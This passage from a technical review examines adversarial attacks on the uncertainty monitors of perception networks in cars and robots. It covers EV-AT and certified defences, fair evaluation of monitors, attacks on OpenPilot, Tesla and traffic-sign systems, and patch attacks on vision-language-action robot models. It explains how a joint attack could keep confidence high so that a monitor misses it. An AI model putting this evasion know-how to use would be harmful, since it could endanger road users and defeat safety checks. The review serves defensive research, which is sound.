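Their other defence, compression scaling, adjusts the network's output without changing the network. It raises low confidence values, on the assumption that an accurate network is usually confident and so low confidence probably comes from an attack. It was the strongest method overall in their comparison with existing defences, but they conclude that all the defences still have significant limitations.

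Compression scaling corrects the average calibration error, but it is a poor fit for a safety monitor because it also raises the network's confidence on images it is rightly unsure about. If the mapping keeps the images in the same order of confidence, it can't help with selective prediction either, because an attacked image that ranked above a clean one will still rank above it.

Existing attack detectors were unreliable. SpectralDefense, which looks for traces of an attack in an image's frequencies, had a perfect AUC of 1.00 against an ordinary black-box attack on the CIFAR-100 network. Against the version that only raises confidence, its AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. Its AUC was 0.94 against the white-box version, so the result depends on how the attacker searches.

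### Training the uncertainty as well

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared adversarially trained networks as selective predictors and found that higher accuracy under attack often didn't come with a better uncertainty ranking. They proposed evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), which combines adversarial training with the evidential networks described earlier.

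The attack used in EV-AT changes the image so as to shift the logarithms of the values α_k = e_k + 1, the evidence for each class plus one, as far as possible, whether or not the label flips. Training then minimises

L_EV(α, y) + b · D(log α, log α′)

where L_EV is the usual evidential loss on the clean image, α′ belongs to the attacked image, D measures how far the two sets of values differ and b sets the weight of that difference. The network therefore learns to give the same amount of evidence for each class before and after an attack.

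If no log α_k changes by more than ρ, the total evidence changes by a factor of at most e^ρ, and each class probability by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, a probability of 50% can't rise above about 61%. Training encourages a small ρ, but nothing guarantees one for a new image or a stronger attack.

Sournac and colleagues compared methods by the share of all images that the network both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every possible threshold. Lower is better. For a network that gets 56% of the images right, a perfect ranking scores about 9.7% and a random one 22%. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a WideResNet-34-10. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks, and PGD-100 is PGD with 100 steps.

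| Training method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Accepted errors, AutoAttack | Accepted errors, PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84% | 52% | 12.2 | 15.5 |
| IKL-AT | 83% | 56% | 12.1 | 14.1 |
| TRADES-AWP | 85% | 56% | 11.2 | 13.4 |
| EV-AT | 87% | 56% | 10.4 | 13.1 |

IKL-AT resists attacks on the label better than standard adversarial training does, by almost four percentage points, but its score for accepted errors is practically the same. EV-AT has the best result in every column.

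The last two columns suggest that AutoAttack understates the risk to a monitor. It changes more labels than PGD-100 on average, yet every network's uncertainty ranking looks better under it. This is probably because AutoAttack normally returns the original image when it can't change the label. The remaining correct answers then keep their usual high confidence, which makes them easy to tell apart from the errors. PGD changes every image, so it also makes the remaining correct answers less certain.

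EV-AT's lead over TRADES-AWP is also smaller under PGD-100, about 0.3 points instead of 0.75. Part of the difference may come from the score, because the PGD-100 column uses entropy for every network, while the other column seems to use EV-AT's own score for EV-AT. Both attacks target the label, so a two-stage attack like that of Feng and colleagues would be a harder test of what EV-AT is claimed to protect.

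On CIFAR-100 with basic image alterations in training, however, IKL-AT kept 31% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 28% for EV-AT, and had fewer accepted errors. EV-AT's practical advantages are that it needs only one pass through the network at run time and took about a third less training time than TRADES-AWP.

Even the good methods leave a vehicle with few usable images during an attack. In a related test on CIFAR-10, TRADES-AWP could accept only 26% of the attacked images while keeping the risk of error at 5%, and IKL-AT only 23%. EV-AT accepted more than either, but a vehicle with such a network would still spend much of an attack in its fallback mode.

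### Proofs instead of tests

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the network's answer. The proof holds for every attacker who stays within that limit, however well they know the defence or search for a weakness.

One method computes the range of values that each unit in the network could take if every pixel varied by up to a small amount ε. If the lowest possible output for the predicted class is above the highest possible output for every other class, no attack within ε can change the label. These ranges widen from layer to layer, so the method often fails to certify images whose label no such attack could change.

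Defences with such proofs are much less accurate. Tramèr cites a 2020 classifier that is provably correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 4/255, about half the accuracy of the best uncertified classifier against known attacks at that budget. A certified detector from 2021 reached 37% at 8/255, nearly the same accuracy at twice the budget, as his theorem would predict. Newer methods may have improved on both results.

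A certified classifier can also serve as a monitor. Tramèr proved that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if any change within ε/2 would give it a different label. In practice, it can reject whenever it cannot prove that no such change exists, but this proof often fails for clean images too. With the classifier above, the monitor would reject or mislabel about 61% of clean images, so a vehicle that relied on it would hardly move.

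Other certificates cover the confidence score. The software runs the network on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and averages the results. The average can't change quickly as the image changes, which gives a provable limit on the confidence within a given distance of the original image. Obadinma and colleagues tried such a method, developed by Kumar and others in 2020, and found that their attacks barely affected the certified lower limit. A monitor against joint attacks would also need an upper limit on confidence in a wrong class. The method is slow because it needs many noisy copies, and Obadinma and colleagues note that its accuracy is limited.

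Certified defences against patches use the fact that a patch covers only part of the image. Suppose a classifier is given one vertical band, four columns wide, of an image 32 pixels wide, and casts one vote for each of the band's 32 possible positions, wrapping around at the edge. A patch five columns wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands, so it can change at most eight votes. If "pedestrian" has 24 votes and "empty road" has five, a patch can at worst make it 16 to 13, and "pedestrian" still wins. If the count is 20 to eight, a patch could make it 12 to 16, so the answer is not guaranteed. For this patch and band width, the guarantee requires a lead of more than 16 votes.

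Each vote depends on an eighth of the image, so it is less accurate than a prediction made from the whole image, and the system has to run 32 times per image.

The guarantee is hard to apply on a road because the proof only covers patches up to a certain size in pixels, and a printed patch fills more pixels as the camera gets closer. A poster five columns wide in the image at 20 metres is ten columns wide at 10 metres, and the proof no longer covers it. Raising the limit would lower the share of images that the system can certify.

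Object detection is harder to certify because the defender has to prove that every object still has a box. The same principle applies, but it lowers accuracy, as it did for Saha and colleagues' small-filter detector. Even then, small filters don't protect against a patch stuck on the pedestrian.

### Testing a monitor fairly

Because certified defences have such large drawbacks, most evidence about monitors will keep coming from attacks, and that evidence is only as good as the attack. The test should start from the system's actual output. For an ensemble or a dropout network, this means attacking the averaged prediction, with enough random samples per step to represent the network that will run on the vehicle.

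The attack also has to optimise for both a wrong label and a low uncertainty score, ideally in two stages, and keep the most confident misclassified image it finds. The evaluation should report the share of images that are both misclassified and accepted at a threshold fixed in advance on clean images, along with the false alarm rate at that threshold. An engineer can't determine from an AUC alone how often the vehicle would keep driving.

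A monitor can appear robust because the attack gets no useful gradient. In the span comparison, the network with by far the shortest span on CIFAR-10, at 0.15, treats its layers as a continuous process described by differential equations. Such networks are known to obstruct gradients, and this one's accuracy fell below even AutoAttack's estimate when researchers transferred attacks from another model. Ledda and colleagues marked its result as unreliable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists signs of this problem, such as a single-step attack that beats an iterative one or a black-box attack that beats a white-box one.

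Another way to check the attack is to raise its budget until the defence breaks. A change of half the brightness scale is enough to break an ordinary classifier, because it can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A monitor might rightly reject a grey image, so testing it takes a larger budget. If the attacker may change each pixel by the full scale, they can replace a photograph of a pedestrian with an ordinary photograph of an empty road, which the monitor should accept. If a joint attack's success rate doesn't approach 100% at that budget, its search is failing.

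A robustness claim can also be implausible because it covers such large changes. Tramèr points out that one detector in his survey was reported to withstand an adaptive attack on MNIST with a total change of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have swapped one for the other.

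## Has this been shown on vehicles and robots?

A limited search found no published joint attack on a working vehicle or robot. Several groups have made production cars or real robot arms act on false perception, but they didn't try to get past an uncertainty monitor, and the car makers don't disclose whether one was running. Other groups have tested how a monitor responds to an attack, but only on recorded images or in a simulator, with attackers who ignored the monitor. The racing car described at the start has an uncertainty monitor, but its developers tested it with misplaced cones, not with an attacker.

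### A road patch that lowered the network's confidence

The most detailed test of uncertainty in a driving system concerns lane centring, which steers a car along the middle of its lane. Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, modified OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and attacked it with a pattern on the road surface. The pattern looks like dirt to a driver but makes the network misjudge where the lane runs. An earlier study designed the pattern to push a car out of its lane within a second.

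OpenPilot's network outputs a left lane line, a right lane line, a confidence score for each, and a predicted path. The planner averages the three curves, using the confidence scores as weights, so when confidence in the lines falls, the car relies more on the predicted path. *WIP*, a preliminary paper by Liang, Jiao and colleagues from the same group, tested the attack in the LGSVL driving simulator. Both confidence scores dropped sharply as the car approached the patch, and the predicted path bent towards the opposite lane. The original software therefore gave more weight to a path that the attack had already bent.

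The same drop in confidence makes the attack easy to detect. It began before the car reached the patch and before the car started to drift, while on an ordinary road the confidence stayed fairly stable. Jiao and colleagues used it as a trigger. When the overall confidence c falls below a threshold, their system makes these changes:

- It replaces the current reading with the most confident one from the last seven frames, which cover 0.35 seconds.
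- It moves each lane line inwards by its estimated uncertainty, so the area it treats as safe narrows with distance.
- It steers along a mixture of paths, (1 − c) · cautious path + c · original path. At a confidence of 0.3, the cautious path gets 70% of the weight.
- It brakes hard, down to a set minimum speed.

The uncertainty of each point on a lane line is the sum of two variances. The network predicts one as an estimate of the noise in the data, and the system computes the other from the spread of the outputs across 20 dropout passes. The calculation still runs about 20 times a second.

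| Test | Original OpenPilot, sideways deviation | With the uncertainty-aware system |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded motorway video | more than 1.5 m | about a third of that |
| LGSVL simulator | 0.8 to 1.2 m | 0.1 to 0.4 m |

A car on a motorway leaves its lane when it deviates by about 0.74 metres. By that measure, the original software left the lane in the simulator and the modified version stayed in it. The simulator tests covered patches at three distances and with different shares of changeable pixels, and the modified version reduced the deviation by 55% to 91%. The video test combined recorded images with a model of the car's motion and couldn't change the speed, so the improvement there came from planning and steering alone. In the simulator, braking may also have contributed.

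Jiao and colleagues tested the modified system only against the patch from the earlier study, which was designed to attack the original software. The result shows that a monitor can limit the harm from an attack that happens to lower confidence. An adapted patch would have to bend the detected lane lines while keeping their confidence above the threshold. The protective steps would then stay off, and the original planner would follow the false lines because it gives confident lines more weight.

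The modified planner also gives an attacker something new to manipulate, its uncertainty estimates. When confidence is below the threshold, the cautious path weights each lane line by the other line's uncertainty. If the uncertainties along the left line add up to 30 and those along the right line to 10, the left line gets 25% of the weight and the right line 75%. An attacker who could make the correct line look uncertain and a false one look certain would pull the cautious path towards the false line.

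The seven stored frames would help only briefly, because after 0.35 seconds on a patch, all of them would come from the attacked road. The patch in one of the group's examples is 96 metres long, and a car at 20 metres per second takes almost five seconds to cross it.

### Cars on sale

The closest example of a confident error on a production car is in Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The lab's team had already broken into the car's computer and could read the outputs of its networks. When the team added three small squares to a camera image, the lane network recognised them as a lane, in the lab's words "with a high degree of confidence". The team then put small stickers on the road at a junction, and a Tesla in Autosteer mode drove into the oncoming lane.

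The software filtered out suspected false lanes and tested some of the values it used to build its map, but the fake lane evidently passed. The lab gives no uncertainty score for the drive and didn't design the stickers to keep such a score low. The experiment shows a wrong and confident reading in an image and a wrong action on the road, but it doesn't show that an uncertainty monitor failed.

Hiding a real lane was harder. The patches that removed a lane line from the car's display were so conspicuous that the team expected a driver to notice them. The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines, which would help it detect poorly marked lanes but perhaps also make it too likely to mistake a few stickers for a lane.

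The team also attacked the network that controls the windscreen wipers. By changing the image inside the car's computer, they raised its rain score from 0.01 to 0.82, although a person could hardly see the difference. If the score is a probability, its entropy is 0.47 nats, just below the threshold of 0.5 in the earlier examples. The team later produced the effect with a picture on a television in front of the car.

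Tesla replied that drivers would not face the television scenario, and that the lane result was not a real-world concern because a driver can take over at any time and should be ready to do so. This reasoning depends on the driver noticing an error that the software doesn't report.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions. Later tests on more cars suggest that such results don't carry over easily from one car to another.

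In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 car models from best-selling brands in the United States, with no special access to the cars. They reproduced three published attacks that hide traffic signs, using two public detectors to build them, and drove each car past the printed results on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

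| Published attack | Success on unseen models, original papers | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 19% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 90% | 0 of 10 |

Each combination pairs an attack and a public detector with one car's ability to read either stop signs or speed limit signs. Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, both on the same car's stop sign function, and the other 28 never worked. The attack that performed best on research models had no effect on any car.

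The test conditions may have made it harder to hide the sign than it would be on a road. The cars started about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 5 miles per hour, so the approach took about 22 seconds. At 30 miles per hour it would take less than four, which would give the car far fewer chances to recognise the sign.

A failed attack on a closed system is also hard to interpret. The patch might not have transferred to the car's network, the sign might have become visible for a moment, or some check might have caught the problem, and the driver can't tell which. A successful attack is equally ambiguous because the display would be blank whether the network missed the sign or detected it with too little confidence for the car to show it. The test therefore gives no evidence for or against uncertainty monitors.

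### Errors that have to last

A vehicle's software combines many frames of the same object. Wang and colleagues found that three of their four cars keep a traffic sign in memory by its position. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, and hid the sign for up to a minute. When the cars then drove past the spot, these three still behaved as though the sign were there. Ordinary tracking drops an object within about three seconds.

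This memory makes hiding a sign much harder than inventing one. A hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, and an attack that invents a sign needs to work only once. If the attack works with probability x at each of n independent moments, the chances are

hiding: xⁿ,  inventing: 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ

| Chance at each moment | Sign hidden at all 5 moments | False sign seen at least once in 5 |
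|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 77% | over 99.9% |

Wang and colleagues applied a measure of this kind to attacks on research detectors, using signs they printed and recorded outdoors. Three hiding attacks built with full access to the detector worked in 48%, 57% and 87% of frames, averaged over distance. Their success rates fell to 5%, 7% and 45% when the measure allowed for a car's memory of signs it had already detected. One of the attacks hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, so a car would have read the sign at close range and remembered it.

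Nearby frames are similar, so an attack that works in one will often work in the next. Real hiding attacks should therefore do better than the table suggests. Memory alone can't explain the results on the four cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car whose stop sign function failed did remember signs. Wang and colleagues call memory only one possible major factor.

A joint attack that hides an object would also have to avoid triggering the monitor at each moment. Suppose a patch hides a sign completely at 80% of moments, leaves an uncertain detection at 15% and a confident one at 5%. If a single uncertain moment triggers the fallback, the patch gets through five moments 33% of the time. If the monitor instead ignores one uncertain moment, to avoid reacting to every flicker, and the car doesn't store uncertain detections, the patch gets through 63% of the time.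 Smoothing the uncertainty score over time reduces false alarms, but it can also let an attack succeed despite occasional failures.

Memory can also preserve a mistake. If the network mistakes a false sign for a real one even once, the car may keep the sign in memory after the network stops detecting it. A monitor that scores only the current frame would then have no score for an object that exists only in memory, unless the software stores the uncertainty with the object.

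### When the other sensors are right

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked the network in OpenPilot that estimates the distance to the car ahead. They changed the part of each recorded video frame that showed that car. For cars within 20 metres, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34 metres. The estimate can't be 34 metres too short for a car that close, so the attack made the car seem much farther away. At longer distances the average error was about eight metres. Vehicles usually have other sensors besides cameras, which may correct a confident camera error.

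Chen and colleagues measured the distance error but not the network's uncertainty, so it's unclear whether a confidence check would have caught the attack. A radar reading of 15 metres would contradict a camera estimate of nearly 50, however confident the camera network was. Comparing the two sensors only helps with things both can measure, so radar can confirm that a car is ahead but can't read a speed limit.

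A second sensor isn't enough if the software doesn't compare the two. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked only the cameras of two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. These agents turn sensor data directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. The attacker couldn't see inside them or query them. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that each command changed the car's next sensor readings.

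The group simulated three attacks. One uses sound waves to disturb a camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture. Another uses electromagnetic interference to produce coloured stripes. The third adds small pixel changes that make an object detector report objects that aren't there. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. Hitting a pedestrian, for example, halves the score.

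| Attack | Transfuser's driving score | Interfuser's driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Blur, every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| False objects, every frame | 5 | 50 |
| False objects, every 11th frame | 60 | 42 |
| Strong stripes, every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Strong stripes, every 4th frame | 100 | 13 |

(The rows for false objects use the larger of two perturbation budgets.) Attacking every 11th frame, about twice a second, was still enough to cause collisions or traffic offences in most cases, so these agents didn't get the protection that memory gave the signs. The scores come from a single route of 1,130 metres and vary erratically. For example, Transfuser drove perfectly with strong stripes in every fourth frame but did badly with weak ones. The strong effects of continuous blur are more convincing than any ranking of the other attacks.

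Sahu and colleagues then built a detector, AD², which compares the views of three overlapping cameras with each other and with the previous frame. It is a classifier trained on examples of the three attacks, not an uncertainty monitor. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 clean ones, in 0.16 milliseconds each. The group recorded these images in CARLA and scored the detector on them afterwards, without connecting it to a fallback. The closed-loop figures therefore don't show whether AD² would have protected the agents from the attacks.

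The perfect scores don't rule out false alarms. With none in 1,780 independent clean samples, the true rate could still be about 0.17%, which would mean one false alarm every 30 seconds at 20 frames per second.

Sahu and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. They argue that an adapted attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which background noise makes difficult. This is reasonable for blur and stripes, but it doesn't cover the false objects, because that attack changes pixel values directly. Two comparison methods that look for unfamiliar images without learning from the attacks detected the blur perfectly but did no better than guessing on the false objects. A monitor that treats unfamiliarity as uncertainty might have the same weakness, even against an attacker who doesn't try to evade it.

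### Robot arms

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce the robot's movements. Researchers have attacked these models on physical robots using adversarial patches. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, trained a patch on one model and report that it also worked on other models, tasks and camera positions, and on physical robots. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, let the attacker use only the beginning of a robot's movement and kept the patch fixed for the rest. The patch significantly reduced the share of tasks completed, both in simulation and on real robots.

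Some attacks aim to cause a specific error. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) studies patches meant to push the robot towards an attacker-chosen action whenever the patch is in view. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), the attacker selects which object to disrupt by choosing where to place the patch. An uncertainty monitor would matter most against attacks like these, because a robot that confidently carries out the wrong action can appear to be working normally.

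The attack by Lu and colleagues pushes the network's internal features as far as possible from those of the unpatched image and draws the model's attention to the patch. It doesn't try to keep uncertainty low, and a monitor that measures distance from the training data would probably register such features as unfamiliar. An attack that also kept uncertainty low would have to change the action while keeping the features close to familiar ones, which is a different and perhaps harder objective.

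Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, found a trace of this kind inside two such models, π0.5 and SmolVLA. They tested only in simulation, on ten manipulation tasks. One internal feature became active whenever an adversarial patch was in view. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to detect the patch from the model's internal state, and weakened the feature only when the probe fired. On π0.5, the probe detected 82% to 85% of the steps with a patch in view and raised false alarms on less than 1% of the steps without one.

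| Share of tasks completed | π0.5, patch appears 3 times | π0.5, 10 times | SmolVLA, 3 times | SmolVLA, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch, no defence | 54% | 54% | 41% | 41% |
| Patch, no defence | 47% | 26% | 19% | 6% |
| Patch, with probe | 49% | 32% | 20% | 8% |
| Patch, with perfect detection | 52% | 29% | 23% | 7% |

The last row uses the true times at which the patch appeared, and the tasks still failed about as often as with the probe. The main limitation is therefore how the defence responds after detecting the patch, because weakening one feature doesn't restore the information the model needs to finish the task. The defence also reduced SmolVLA's success rate from 41% to 37% when there was no patch.

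A robot arm could stop at the first alarm. At these detection rates, it would almost certainly stop during an attack in which the patch appeared several times, but it would also often stop when there was no attack. With a false alarm rate of 0.4% per step, a 200-step task would trigger at least one false alarm about 55% of the time, assuming independent errors.

Horiba and colleagues trained a separate probe and patch for each model, and their attacker didn't know about the probe. They leave unfamiliar attacks and physical robots to future work. None of the hardware tests above is known to have included an uncertainty monitor, so there is no evidence on how often a physical patch makes a robot arm both wrong and confident.

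### Forcing a stop

An underconfidence attack raises the uncertainty score to trigger the fallback. The road patch in Jiao and colleagues' test needs no changes to do this. It lowers the lane confidence, and the modified system brakes as hard as it can. The car stays in its lane, but anyone who puts such a patch on a motorway could make every car with this system brake hard at the same place. The experiments had no traffic behind the car, so they don't show how much harm the braking would cause.

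An attacker who only wants to force a stop doesn't have to steer the car, so they have more freedom in designing the pattern. The attack probably still takes some skill, because Liang and colleagues found that confidence hardly changed when an attack was ineffective. It is easier against a system that brakes on a single uncertain frame, since the attacker only has to raise uncertainty for a moment. Requiring several uncertain frames makes forced stops harder, but it also makes it easier for a hiding patch to succeed, as the earlier example shows.

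An attacker can also stop a car by making it detect a false stop sign, and the position memory makes this easier. In Wang and colleagues' tests on research detectors, after allowing for that memory, one published method produced a false sign in 64% of attempts on models it wasn't built for, but hid a real sign in only 12%. As with APRICOT's false objects, a monitor that responds by slowing the car wouldn't help.

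In the simulator tests, Interfuser, which has a safety controller that limits what the car may do, generally lost less performance under attack than Transfuser. With no attack, it was so cautious that it drove slowly, stopped unnecessarily and ran out of time after 74% of the route. It completed the whole route with weak stripes in every frame, so its score without an attack is a poor baseline for measuring damage.

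Defences can cause needless braking too. Chen and colleagues tried randomly resizing and padding the images before passing them to the network, which disrupts small pixel changes. Against the strongest attack, this cut the error in estimated distance to nearby cars from 34 metres to 5. But it made cars 60 to 80 metres away appear more than 20 metres closer, even when the only disturbance was random noise that had almost no effect without the defence.

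Designers can reduce the damage by choosing a milder response. Jiao and colleagues' system slows to a minimum speed instead of stopping in the lane. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that parks the car safely, but leave this to future work.

### Who faced a monitor

The table sorts these tests by where they took place and whether the attacker had to deal with an uncertainty monitor.

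| Study | Setting | Uncertainty monitor | Did the attacker target it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Recorded video | None among the defences described here | No |
| Jiao and colleagues | Recorded video and simulator | Lane confidence and dropout | No |
| Sahu and colleagues | Simulator, and images recorded in it | No, a trained attack classifier | No |
| Horiba and colleagues | Simulator | No, a trained patch probe | No |
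| Manchingal and colleagues | Real racing car | Entropy | No attack |
| Lu and colleagues | Simulator and real robots | None known | No |
| Tencent Keen Security Lab | Car on sale | Not disclosed | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Four cars on sale | Not disclosed | No |

The table includes no test on a real vehicle or robot in which an attacker targets an uncertainty monitor. The searches were limited and didn't cover drones specifically. Car makers and security firms may also have run such tests without publishing them. Even a thorough search that found no published attack wouldn't show that the attack is impossible.

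Outsiders may have had practical reasons not to try. Wang and colleagues note that commercial sign recognition systems are closed and that no general method exists for recovering how they work. Tencent's team could read network outputs only because it had broken into the car's computer. Without such access, a researcher can't see an uncertainty score or tell whether an attack kept it low. There may also have been no uncertainty monitor to defeat. Jiao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, commercial driver-assistance systems didn't take perception uncertainty into account. If so, an ordinary attack would have been enough.

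Access is not a problem with OpenPilot, because its code is public and the uncertainty-aware version already exists in a simulator. A direct test would optimise the road patch both to push the car out of its lane and to keep the lane confidence above the threshold. Researchers would then compare the deviation with the 0.1 to 0.4 metres that Jiao and colleagues measured. If the car stayed in its lane, they would have to show that their search for a patch was strong enough. If it left the lane, they could print the patch and repeat the test on a closed track. Manufacturers could run the same experiment on their own cars, since they know the parameters and the threshold.
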